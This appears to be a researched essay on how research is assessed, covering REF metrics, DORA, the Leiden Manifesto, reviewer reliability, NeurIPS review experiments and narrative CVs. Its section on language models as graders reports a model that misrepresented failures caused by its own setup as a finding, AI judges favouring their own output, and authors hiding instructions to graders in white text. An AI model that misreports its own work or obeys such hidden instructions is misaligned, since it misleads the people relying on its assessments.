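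HEFCE also tested whether panels gave the same stars to papers with the same metrics, whoever submitted them, and found that in a few subjects they did not. In psychology, computer science, architecture and economics, women's papers were less likely to get four stars than men's papers with similar metrics. The same was true of early-career researchers' papers in economics and social work. HEFCE ran this test for two groups in 36 subjects. If it used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results, fewer than the six it found.

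The panels may have been biased against women and early-career researchers, in which case metrics would have treated them more fairly. Alternatively, the papers may have differed in ways that metrics miss. Wilsdon and colleagues summarised the finding as a difference in how well metrics correlate with scores for these groups, which is a different claim. HEFCE checked whether any metric predicted scores better for one group than another and found no consistent difference.

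### Wrong about papers, right about departments

The REF funds universities for whole submissions and doesn't publish scores for single papers. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, argue that HEFCE was therefore wrong to test whether metrics matched peer review on individual papers. A metric can misjudge many papers and still get a department about right, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

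Suppose three departments submit 50 papers each. The panel gives four stars to 45 of the 150, and the funder separately lists the 45 with the most citations.

| Department | Four stars from the panel | Among the most cited | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 24 | 15 |
| B | 15 | 16 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 24 |

Citations agree poorly with the panel on individual papers. Selecting papers by citations includes 21 that the panel didn't give four stars and leaves out 21 that it did. The correlation between the two lists is only 0.33, about what HEFCE found. But no department's total is off by more than one paper. In department A, for example, the citation-based list leaves out ten of the panel's four-star papers and includes nine others, so its total is only one lower.

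The mistakes cancel only if they are spread evenly. If department C specialised in a topic that few people cite, its mistakes would all go the same way, and adding more papers wouldn't help. Computer science may be an example. Dix's *Citations and Sub-Area Bias in the UK Research Assessment Process* compared citations with the REF 2014 results in that subject and found signs that the panel had favoured some areas of computing, which benefited some universities. Citations would then have been a useful check on the panel, unless they were themselves biased towards some areas.

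Traag and Waltman compared the share of each university's papers that got four stars with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in clinical medicine, public health, chemistry and economics, but 0.39 in mathematics.

Comparing totals instead of shares can make citations seem to agree with peer review more closely than they do. A department with 500 papers will usually have more four-star papers and more highly cited ones than a department with 20, even if citations are unrelated to quality. The correlation of totals was 0.96 in mathematics and 0.98 in biology. Yet in biology, switching to citations would typically have changed a university's count of four-star papers, and so roughly its funding, by 32%.

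The equivalent figure in physics was 12%. Some results would also have changed if a second panel had scored the same work. Nobody has measured how much REF panels would disagree with each other, so Traag and Waltman simulated it. They reran the assessment 1,000 times with an assumed amount of random error in the scoring, then did the same with a larger error. For many subjects, the reruns changed a university's count by 10% to 15%. On those assumptions, replacing the physics panel with citations would have changed the results about as much as replacing it with another panel.

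The argument is good, but it depends on a guess about how much error the panels make, and the more error one assumes, the better citations look. Some panels were also given citation data in 2014, which would bring their results closer to those based on citations. And although a typical change is 12%, some are much larger. Aberystwyth's physicists would have had 255% more four-star papers if judged by citations, well outside the range of the simulated reruns.

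Traag and Waltman found high agreement between metrics and panels using the papers that universities had chosen to submit, but choosing them was a large part of what universities spent their £212 million on. To avoid that cost, a funder would have to count everything a university published, and there is much less evidence that metrics would agree with panels in that case. Elsevier, which owns the Scopus database, did an analysis that counted everything and found correlations of only about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine. It also used different data and a different way of adjusting for field, so the choice of papers may not explain the whole gap, though Traag and Waltman think it is one of the most likely reasons.

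Jump (2015) reports in *Can the research excellence framework run on metrics?* that academics drew opposite conclusions from Elsevier's figures. One said they further weakened the case for metrics. Another, Chambers, thought they showed that a simple metric could predict the results, but wanted any replacement to combine several metrics so that universities couldn't easily game it.

### Once the metric pays

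All these correlations come from a period when the REF didn't pay for citations. Traag and Waltman estimate that a four-star paper earned its university about £10,000 a year after 2014. If the funder had instead paid that sum for each paper among the 10% most cited, a department with a paper a few citations short of the line could have gained £10,000 a year by getting those citations. Researchers have since bought 50 citations for a small fee. HEFCE saw a similar problem with counting tweets, because it doubted that anyone could separate genuine interest from the university's own publicity.

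Honest researchers could also weaken the correlation by moving to topics that attract more citations. Traag and Waltman, who don't recommend replacing the panels, worry that a metric could reward bad research methods if those methods attract citations.

It is hard to say how far the correlation would fall. Italian professors raised their self-citation rate by only about 10% after citation thresholds came in, and if everyone inflates equally, the ranking stays the same. The damage comes when some departments game citations more than others, and the least scrupulous move up the ranking. A funder that had abolished its panels would have trouble noticing this, because the evidence that citations worked came from the panels' scores. A funder could keep a small panel to read a random sample of papers in each assessment and compare its scores with the citation counts.

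### Responsible metrics

Wilsdon and colleagues proposed "responsible metrics", with five dimensions, rather than a ban on numbers. The examples here are illustrative, and some come from cases in earlier sections.

| Dimension | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The most accurate and complete data available | Not ranking classics departments by citations when HEFCE could match only 17% of their outputs |
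| Humility | Numbers that support expert judgement without replacing it | A physics panel that sees citation counts but can still give four stars to an uncited paper |
| Transparency | Data and methods that the people under assessment can check | Letting a researcher with a reported self-citation rate of 92% show that the true rate is under 25% |
| Diversity | Allowance for differences between fields and careers, and more than one indicator | Comparing mathematicians' citations with those of other mathematicians, and giving credit for software |
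| Reflexivity | Watching how an indicator changes behaviour, and updating it | Clarivate's decision to drop mathematics from its list of highly cited researchers |

Humility is the hardest of these to enforce, because a committee that has seen an applicant's h-index can always say that the number only informed the discussion, and nobody outside the room can tell whether that is true.

The review made 20 recommendations. Universities should publish their principles for assessing research and consider signing DORA, the declaration against judging research by journal impact factor. Publishers should stop relying on impact factors in their advertising. REF panels should keep receiving citation data where it helps, and case studies should report numbers in consistent units so readers can compare them. Several recommendations concern infrastructure, such as giving every researcher a unique ID (ORCID)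 so that databases don't confuse people with the same name. Wilsdon and colleagues also asked for more research on research funding and promised an annual "Bad Metric" prize for the worst use of an indicator.

The UK funding bodies commissioned a follow-up, *Harnessing the Metric Tide* (Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon, 2022). The three report in Research Professional News that there has been visible progress on almost all of the 2015 recommendations. REF 2021 had clearer rules for using numbers. The UK had gained a Forum for Responsible Research Metrics in 2016, as the review had proposed, and a Research on Research Institute in 2019. But Wilsdon was assessing progress on his own review, and new guidelines and committees are easier to observe than whether promotion panels have stopped looking up impact factors.

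Curry and colleagues again advised against an all-metric REF. Times Higher Education reported their view that relying only on metrics would be particularly unwise for assessing impact, because no available indicator provides nearly as much detail as a case study. They also wanted the REF to have fewer purposes, and asked universities and others to rethink rankings.

### Language models as assessors

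A language model can read what a paper says, which a citation count does not record. It can do this in the week the paper appears, before anyone has had time to cite it. If its judgement were good enough, a funder could get something like a panel's assessment at about the cost of a metric.

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist who served on the Metric Tide's steering group, has done much of the work on this. He and his colleagues first trained conventional machine-learning systems to predict REF scores from citations and other article details, which worked best in medicine, the physical sciences and economics. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, then asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a language model that was small even by 2024 standards, to score the quality of up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 subjects based on their titles and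 abstracts.

ChatGPT's scores correlated positively with the REF 2021 results in nearly every subject, but the positive correlations ranged from 0.78 in psychology to 0.08 in philosophy. In clinical medicine the correlation was −0.12, even though citations had agreed best with the panels in that subject in 2014. ChatGPT's scores also tended to be more lenient for health and physical sciences than for other fields, so a university couldn't use them to compare a chemist with a historian.

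These correlations need careful interpretation because the REF doesn't release scores for individual articles, so Thelwall and Yaghi compared each article's score with the average for the department that submitted it. A model could do well on this test by recognising topics or prose typical of strong departments, without being able to tell a department's best paper from its worst. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes a more direct test, comparing models' scores and reviews with those specialists gave to individual articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. However, this test covers only one department in one field.

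*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's scores agree better with experts when it gets only the title and abstract than when it gets the full text. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) finds that the two inputs work about equally well, and concludes that the scores are "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". If a model were checking whether the method supports the conclusion, seeing the method should help. Panel members can read past the abstract, even if a tired one with hundreds of papers to score may not get far, and an author who knows this has a reason to get the rest of the paper right.

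Most of that evidence comes from models now far behind the best. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, November 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which newer models and well-paid experts reviewed the same unpublished papers. An AI judge preferred the AI's reviews in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written. The editors' preference is stronger evidence, since an AI judge might simply like AI prose.

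A reviewer can helpfully identify 15 real faults in a paper without being good at deciding whether it deserves three stars or four. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, grading them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did worse on open-ended tasks that called for judgement than on clearly defined ones. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A model that makes this mistake in its own experiment may well miss it when assessing someone else's.

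In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard. A model used as a judge can also be biased towards its own output, and this bias may not fade as models improve. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models favoured their own output as much as less capable ones did, and sometimes more.

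### Writing for a machine grader

If a funder grades applications with a language model, applicants who have the same model write their text may gain an advantage over those who write their own. The funder could use a different company's model, but applicants would soon work out which one, or try several. Some AI safety programmes already use language models to help select fellows.

More generally, authors can practise on a machine grader. An author can run 20 versions of an abstract through a language model in minutes and submit the one that scores highest, which nobody can do with a REF panel. Suppose that rewording an abstract shifts the model's score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 stars. The best of 20 versions will score, on average, almost 0.4 stars higher than a typical one, even though the research is the same. An honest author who asks the model for advice and accepts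 whatever raises the score will end up with a similarly inflated score.

Because the abstract counts for so much, changing it is also the easiest way to influence the grade. An author can call the work original, significant and rigorous, which are the REF's own criteria, and leave the limitations until late in the paper. An author could also hide instructions to the grader in white text on a white page, as some people already do with references. Software can easily find hidden text, but it's harder to detect an abstract that slightly overstates what the paper shows, because someone has to read the paper and compare the two.

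Averaging won't solve this problem for a machine grader. It helped with citations in the example of the three departments because random mistakes cancel over 50 papers. But if a university uses the grader to revise all 50 abstracts before submitting them, the scores all rise together, and universities that don't do this fall behind.

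## DORA and the Leiden Manifesto: rules for using metrics

The Metric Tide review suggested that universities consider signing DORA, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment. Thousands of people and organisations have signed it, and hundreds of organisations have joined a newer European coalition with similar aims. The Leiden Manifesto, which five researchers published in *Nature* in April 2015, sets out principles for metrics of every kind. None of these initiatives is legally binding, so their effect depends on what committees do in private.

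### DORA's rule about journals

On 16 December 2012, about 20 editors and publishers of scientific journals met in San Francisco during the annual meeting of the American Society for Cell Biology. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist who later chaired DORA's steering committee, reports that much of their discussion was about finding a better journal metric. The declaration they posted in May 2013 went further, recommending first that nobody use a journal-based metric such as the impact factor "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", to assess a scientist's contributions, or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund.

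The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA) lists four faults in the impact factor. A few articles collect most of a journal's citations. The figure varies by field and mixes different kinds of article, such as reviews and research papers. Editors can manipulate the impact factor, and the public can't see the data behind it.

The other 17 recommendations are for funders, universities, publishers, suppliers of metrics and researchers. Funders should state how they judge applicants' productivity and make clear, especially to early-career researchers, that a paper's content matters much more than its metrics or the journal it appeared in. They should also consider datasets, software and other outputs, and look for several kinds of impact, including influence on policy and practice.

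A committee that looks only at journals could miss widely used work. The Canadian geriatrician Réjean Hébert, for example, developed a questionnaire for assessing the needs of elderly patients and published it in a journal with an impact factor of two. About 20 million people a year now use it, according to University Affairs' *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment continues to gain traction*.

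DORA allows some uses of metrics, though Social Science Space describes a survey in which three respondents worried that an institution that signed might feel unable to use them at all. The declaration encourages publishers to provide metrics for individual articles, and researchers to use a range of them as evidence in personal statements. But it also says committee members should judge scientific content rather than publication metrics, so applicants may present figures to which the committee should give little weight.

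### One paper and its journal's average

Suppose two journals have each published ten papers, which received these citations in the year that counts towards the impact factor:

| Paper | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal A | 60 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Journal B | 22 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

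Journal A's impact factor is twice Journal B's, but only two of Journal A's papers reach that journal's average. If we draw one paper at random from each journal, the paper from Journal A has a 52% chance of having more citations, a 38% chance of having fewer, and a 10% chance of having the same number. Without its one paper with 60 citations, Journal A's average would be 4.4, which is lower than Journal B's.

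Ludo Waltman, who co-wrote the Leiden Manifesto, and Vincent Traag argued in 2020 that skewed citations don't prove the average useless, because a paper's own citations may be a poor guide to its value. Suppose Journal A's referees are so good that all ten papers are equally valuable, and luck determines which ones get cited. The journal's average is then a better guide to the tenth paper's value than its own count of zero. Consistent with this argument, HEFCE found that the best journal measures matched REF scores better than raw citation counts did.

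The medical physicist Jinzhong Yang defended the impact factor in a published debate, *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists*, partly by citing studies that found it correlates with journals' quality and reputation. But a committee has to judge individual papers, and their quality varies even within a good journal.

Two reasons besides the skewed distribution of citations support DORA's rule. A committee that has the paper can learn more by reading it than by looking at the journal's name. Rewarding journal names also leads researchers to chase them and gives editors a reason to inflate their journals' impact factors, as the Brazilian editors did with their citation cartel.

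### Ten principles for every metric

*The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) states that specialists in measuring research already knew all ten of its principles. The problem was that these specialists were absent when evaluators reported to university administrators.

The Leiden Manifesto says that numbers should support expert assessment without replacing it (principle 1), and that anyone assessing an individual should read and judge a portfolio of that person's work (principle 7). The h-index is a poor substitute for reading, partly because it rises with age even if the researcher publishes nothing new. It also depends on the database, and some computer scientists have an h-index of about 10 in the Web of Science but 20 to 30 in Google Scholar.

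Principles 2, 3 and 6 guard against unfair comparisons. Evaluators should measure research against its own mission, protect good work on local subjects, and allow for differences between fields. Hicks and colleagues describe some European historians in a psychology department who got a low rating in a national assessment because they wrote books instead of articles in journals covered by the Web of Science.

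Hicks and colleagues recommend measuring citations by percentile, for example by whether a paper is among the 10% most cited in its field. Suppose a university has 1,000 papers with an average of 5 citations each, and 100 of them are in the top 10%. One more paper with 5,000 citations would double the average to about 10, but raise the share in the top 10% only from 10% to 10.1%. Percentiles limit the effect of one famous paper, though someone still has to decide which papers belong to the field.

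Even a fair comparison goes wrong if the data are bad. Under the Leiden Manifesto, evaluators should keep their data and methods open and simple (principle 4), let the people under assessment check them (principle 5), and avoid false precision (principle 8). Openness can help evaluators improve their metrics. In 2010, a public debate led a research centre involved in the manifesto to revise how it calculated one of its main indicators.

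Under the last two principles, evaluators should anticipate how people will respond to indicators, use several indicators instead of one (principle 9), and review them regularly (principle 10). Hicks and colleagues give the example of Australia's payment per paper and suggest that article quality fell, but other researchers have since disputed this. Using several indicators helps less if they share a weakness, as with Italy's thresholds, where the same self-citations could raise two scores.

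DORA rules out using journal-based metrics to judge papers and people. The Leiden Manifesto covers all metrics and says good ones should improve peer review, partly by exposing bias. HEFCE, for example, needed metrics to notice that some REF panels may have been biased against women. UEFISCDI, Romania's research funder, takes a similar view in its *Guidance on Appropriate and Inappropriate Uses of Quantitative Metrics in Research Assessment* (2026), which explains how proposal reviewers can use numbers responsibly rather than trying to eliminate them.

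A university can partly check whether it follows DORA by searching its policies for the words "impact factor". To check whether it follows the Leiden Manifesto, it must find out how its committees use every number they see. UKSG (2021), a British association of librarians and publishers, called the manifesto the greater commitment for a university.

### What happens after signing

DORA had more than 25,000 signatories in 2025, according to Social Science Space. Many are individuals, but Research Professional News reports that more than 2,250 organisations have signed.

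Six years after DORA appeared, the impact factor was still common in North American promotion rules. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) covers 864 documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. At 40% of the research-intensive universities, at least one document mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term. Of all the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document, 13% expressed caution, and none prohibited it.

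An environmental institute at Loyola University multiplied each paper's citations by its journal's impact factor. A paper with 10 citations would score 200 in a journal with an impact factor of 20, but only 20 in a journal with an impact factor of 2. The institute's guidelines described the formula as an incentive to publish in the highest-quality journals.

McKiernan and colleagues didn't compare signatories with other universities, so their figures can't show whether signing had any effect. They also left out vaguer phrases such as "top-tier journal", so they probably undercounted the rules that reward journal prestige. On the other hand, some of the rules they counted may still be in handbooks even though committees ignore them.

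Promotion policies are similar worldwide. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) analyses 532 policies for promotion to full professor in 121 countries. An estimated 92% assess research with quantitative measures and 77% with qualitative ones. Policies covering 11% of candidates explicitly warn against misusing citation and publication metrics. But 73% of the policies don't mention citations, so committees in many places are free to ignore citations.

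A 2023 survey of 59 British universities and colleges comes closer to testing whether institutions keep their promises. *Mind the Gap* (Di Donato, Mannocci and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 53% of those with both a responsible assessment policy and a promotion policy had inconsistencies between the two. Some promotion policies still emphasised impact factors and citation counts.

Di Donato and colleagues examined their own employer, Italy's National Research Council (CNR), which signed a European agreement on assessment reform in November 2022 and announced a round of promotions in July 2023. The promotion rules quoted the agreement's main commitments and, for the top grade of researcher, gave 40 of the 100 points to a narrative CV. But 90 independent committees set 4,090 detailed criteria for awarding the points. Di Donato and colleagues asked, among other things, whether a committee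 could apply these criteria without looking at the content of the work. Many committees still used mechanical scores and journal-based indicators, and most undervalued or excluded some contributions, such as teaching or policy advice.

Some of their tests were strict. A committee fully met the commitment to recognise diverse contributions only if every type of work could earn the maximum score, so one that gave a translation fewer points than a research article would fall short. The committees had also had little time to change their habits. But the result shows how far the people who award the points can depart from a commitment their organisation has signed.

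Curry accepts that the complaint that signing is often for show is partly true. He says DORA has neither the resources nor the wish to police its signatories. In 2024 DORA published a policy that organisations should state publicly when they signed, how DORA's principles fit their goals, and what they plan to do. UKSG had already warned that "signed/not signed" had itself become a misleading indicator and, like the impact factor, a lazy shortcut.

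Funders can do more because they control money. Since 2021, Wellcome, a large British foundation for health research, has required the organisations it funds to commit publicly to judging research on its merits, for instance by signing DORA. It can ask for evidence of this in an audit. This gives universities a strong reason to sign and revise their written policies. But an auditor who read only CNR's official calls would have found the agreement's commitments there and missed what the committees did.

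### China's order and Europe's coalition

Hicks and colleagues noted in 2015 that some universities in Scandinavia and China allocated research money or bonuses by formula, for example by paying researchers for a paper in a journal with an impact factor above 15. In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for papers in the Science Citation Index. They also told universities to stop using the number of such papers, or their impact factors, as direct grounds for hiring and promotion. Assessors should instead judge a few representative works. The science ministry also introduced a new quota, as it wanted at least a third of the representative papers to come from Chinese journals.

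A ministry can end cash bonuses fairly quickly, because a payment is easy to define and to find in the accounts. It is much harder to tell whether a committee has read someone's representative works or just checked which journals published them.

European reform is voluntary but has deadlines. The 2022 Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, which CNR signed, commits signatories to recognise diverse contributions, rely mainly on qualitative judgement, abandon "inappropriate uses" of journal- and publication-based metrics, and avoid using rankings of research organisations. The word "inappropriate" leaves a university some room to decide that its own uses are fine. Most signatories also belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). They are supposed to publish an action plan within a year of signing and, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, to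 complete one review of their assessment practices by 2027.

*Celebrating 3 Years of CoARA* (Girod, 2025) reports that the coalition had 787 members and the agreement had 908 signatories in December 2025. *CoARA by numbers* (Pölönen and Rushforth) found that 13% of Europe's higher education institutions had signed by August 2025. Among those in the Leiden Ranking, which covers research-intensive universities, the share was 52%. But CoARA's *Action Plans Analysis* shows only 288 plans by June 2026, fewer than one for every three signatories, though some had signed too recently for one to be due. In a 2024 survey by a CoARA working group (cited by Di Donato and colleagues), 70.9% of institutions said that reform was under way or planned, but only 10.9% had fully implemented it.

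The European Commission published an independent study of 263 action plans in June 2026. According to SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on*, most plans specifically address diverse contributions, but only about one in six gives details on avoiding rankings. The biggest obstacle was that many institutions were waiting for governments, ministries or funders to decide. For instance, an Italian university that signed in 2022 could not waive the citation thresholds that the state had set for professors.

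CoARA (2026) wants the EU to recognise the agreement's principles in the planned ERA Act, a law on European research policy. *Research assessment reform as a key part of the ERA Act*, a paper for the same consultation, proposes a European observatory to monitor how institutions carry out the reforms. If the observatory examined committees' scoring criteria, as Di Donato and colleagues did, it could learn much more than it would from a list of signatures.

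### Who gains when the numbers go

Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion. About 170 Dutch academics objected in an open letter. They feared that assessment would become more arbitrary, and that young Dutch scientists would struggle to compete for posts and grants abroad, where committees still cared about journals. If many institutions change together, as CoARA's members are trying to do, young scientists will be at less of a disadvantage abroad, but assessment could still become more arbitrary.

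Committees use journal names partly to save time and partly because their members can't all be experts in a candidate's field, as *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* notes, drawing on the open-access advocate Peter Suber. If committees stop looking at journal names and still don't read the papers, they will have to rely on whatever else is in the file, such as the candidate's university, supervisor and letters of recommendation.

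Suppose 60% of applicants from famous universities are strong researchers, compared with 20% of those from unknown ones. In both groups, half of the strong researchers and 10% of the other applicants have a paper in a selective journal. The table shows the chance that each of two applicants is strong, given what the committee looks at.

| Applicant | University only | University and journals |
|---|---|---|
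| Famous university, no paper in a selective journal | 60% | 45% |
| Unknown university, paper in a selective journal | 20% | 56% |

A committee will choose the first applicant over the second unless it considers journals. The journal's name is weak evidence, but it may be the only evidence in the file that can outweigh a university's reputation. The example assumes that editors treat both applicants alike. If working at a famous university helps get papers accepted, fewer strong researchers from unknown universities will have a paper in such a journal.

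Reformers reply that metrics favour insiders too. Lim and colleagues point out that citations reflect social networks, so a researcher with few connections may well have fewer citations. They think transparency does more for fairness than the supposed objectivity of metrics. Curry argues that no assessment is fully objective and that metrics also depend on human judgement. He wants organisations to say which contributions they value and to set clear, achievable standards. At present, organisations praise "excellence", which researchers take to mean big grants and papers in top journals.

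Publishing standards would address the complaint that junior researchers won't know what committees want. It would do less to prevent favouritism, because a rejected candidate can check her citation count but not whether the panel was right to call her work unoriginal. Citations are biased, but that doesn't show that a committee's judgement is less biased. CNR's committees may have kept their mechanical scores partly because these are easier to defend to a losing candidate. A researcher from an unknown university does best when a committee reads her work, and an organisation that drops the impact factor has to pay for the time this takes.

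DORA's latest advice to funders deals with part of this problem. In May 2026, DORA published a guide with Science Europe and a working group of the Global Research Council, which brings together the heads of research funders. The summary, DORA's *Implementing Responsible Research Assessment at RFOs* (2026), advises funders to tell reviewers which measures they must not use, such as journal prestige and the h-index. It also advises them to recruit panel members openly from outside established networks, have reviewers calibrate their scores, give applicants feedback, and encourage grantees to report negative results. Open recruitment is the most direct response to the worry about insiders, though in a small field most people who can judge the work may already know the applicants.

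In the briefs accompanying its guide *Implementing Responsible Research Assessment at Research Funding Organizations* (2026), DORA states that responsible assessment can improve the quality and impact of funded research. It cites a 2014 article on reducing waste in medical research and a 2021 blueprint for a network on reproducibility. Neither is a trial of what happens when a funder changes its rules. DORA also suggests starting with small pilots, which a funder could use to get better evidence. Two panels could assess the same applications, one with journal names and citation counts and one without, and the funder could compare how applicants from little-known institutions fare.

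## Narrative CVs, lotteries and the reliability of reviewers

DORA and the initiatives that followed it ask committees to rely more on reading and less on metrics. This helps applicants only if different readers would reach similar verdicts, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. Some funders have responded by changing what reviewers see, while others decide close cases by lottery or have applicants review one another.

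### How far experts agree

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually has about three scientists score a grant proposal before a panel discusses it. Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that each reviewer was consistent across applications, but that two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses could give very different scores.

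Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in these mock panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.08 before the panels met. It rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, as members persuaded one another, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

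*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows why Pier's result doesn't prove that grant review is arbitrary, although other writers have cited it as proof. NIH had funded all 25 applications in Pier's experiment, which put them in roughly the top 18%, so there was little difference in quality for reviewers to detect. Erosheva and colleagues examined 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, at 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best two-thirds of the applications, the estimate fell to zero.

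Other studies are less encouraging. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had initially turned down. They estimated a reliability of only 0.2 for three reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29.

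A funder can compensate for unreliable reviews by averaging more of them. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.25, three reviews give 0.50 and nine give 0.75. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach that threshold, but they had three to five.

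Choosing better reviewers may help less than hoped. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only about 3% of the variation in disagreement to reviewers' stable habits, such as harsh marking. Outside experts disagreed with one another about 15% more than panel members did, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received the hardest applications.

Low reliability also limits how closely any other measure can match reviewers' scores, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect measure of what reviewers have in common would correlate only 0.5 with one reviewer's scores. A weak correlation between a metric or an AI grader and a human reviewer may therefore be partly due to noise in the reviewer's scores.

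But reviewers can agree without being accurate. For example, a funder could get excellent agreement by telling them all to rank applicants by h-index. In Forscher's data, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, possibly because they could all count past grants and publications.

### NeurIPS judges the same papers twice

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the larger 2021 experiment, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

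| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted, including withdrawn papers | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Share of papers not accepted that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate as the real ones, would have disagreed on 35% of papers in 2021. The real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated the process. The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight". One nominated 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

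Many of the split decisions were close. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the committees' senior members about them, the members answered 48% of the time that the paper could have gone either way. Authors may also have added to the disagreement, because some replied only to the kinder reviewers. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

Acceptance at NeurIPS is therefore limited evidence of quality. Based on the 2021 figures, another committee would have accepted 49% of the accepted papers and 15% of the others. Acceptance is even weaker evidence when authors can resubmit rejected papers to other conferences. If three similar conferences each have a 15% chance of accepting a paper and decide independently, the paper has a 39% chance of getting into at least one. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and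 found that 427 had appeared elsewhere, many at other leading conferences.

Counting acceptances doesn't help much in judging researchers who have submitted only a few papers. Suppose two equally good researchers each submit four papers, and every paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. Their totals will differ by two or more 29% of the time, and a gap that size could easily decide who gets a job. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers, especially those early in their careers, by how many papers they have at top conferences.

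They also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and the accepted papers, like Pier's 25 applications, had already been through a selection. Still, the results fit the other evidence that reviewers are better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work.

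### CVs written in prose

If reviewers agree most about publication records, a reform that hides those records may make their verdicts less consistent, even if it makes them fairer. Narrative CVs, which ask researchers to describe selected contributions in prose, are a test of this. Kaltenbrunner, Buckley Woods and Varga (2024) explain in *Taming complexity* that these CVs usually supplement some traditional information instead of replacing all of it.

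The UK's template, the Résumé for Research and Innovation, asks about contributions to knowledge, to other people's development, to the research community and to society. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) asks for education, employment and major achievements, with a few selected works for the achievements. It also gives reviewers the applicant's "net academic age", the full-time equivalent years since their PhD, so that they don't penalise someone who took parental leave. According to ChemistryViews, the plan in 2022 was for four narratives of 200 words each.

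When a CV omits the publication list, reviewers often look for it elsewhere. SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), carried out by outside consultants, found that many panel members still sought out publication lists. The consultants recommended that SNSF accept this and direct panel members to ORCID, the researcher ID system, while continuing to forbid impact factors and the h-index. DORA (2024) describes a panel member who, when reminded what the panel should consider, made a disapproving gesture and kept searching for a publication. Some reviewers may do this because they think publications are relevant to the project they are assessing.

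The best survey evidence comes from Luxembourg's national research fund, the FNR, which has used narrative CVs since 2021. The share of applicants satisfied with the format rose from 48% in 2021 to 64% in 2023. But the response rate among applicants fell from over half to 28%, so people who disliked the format may have stopped answering. Three-quarters of the applicants who replied in 2023 said the narrative took longer to write than an ordinary CV. Almost equal shares of reviewers found assessment harder, easier and about the same.

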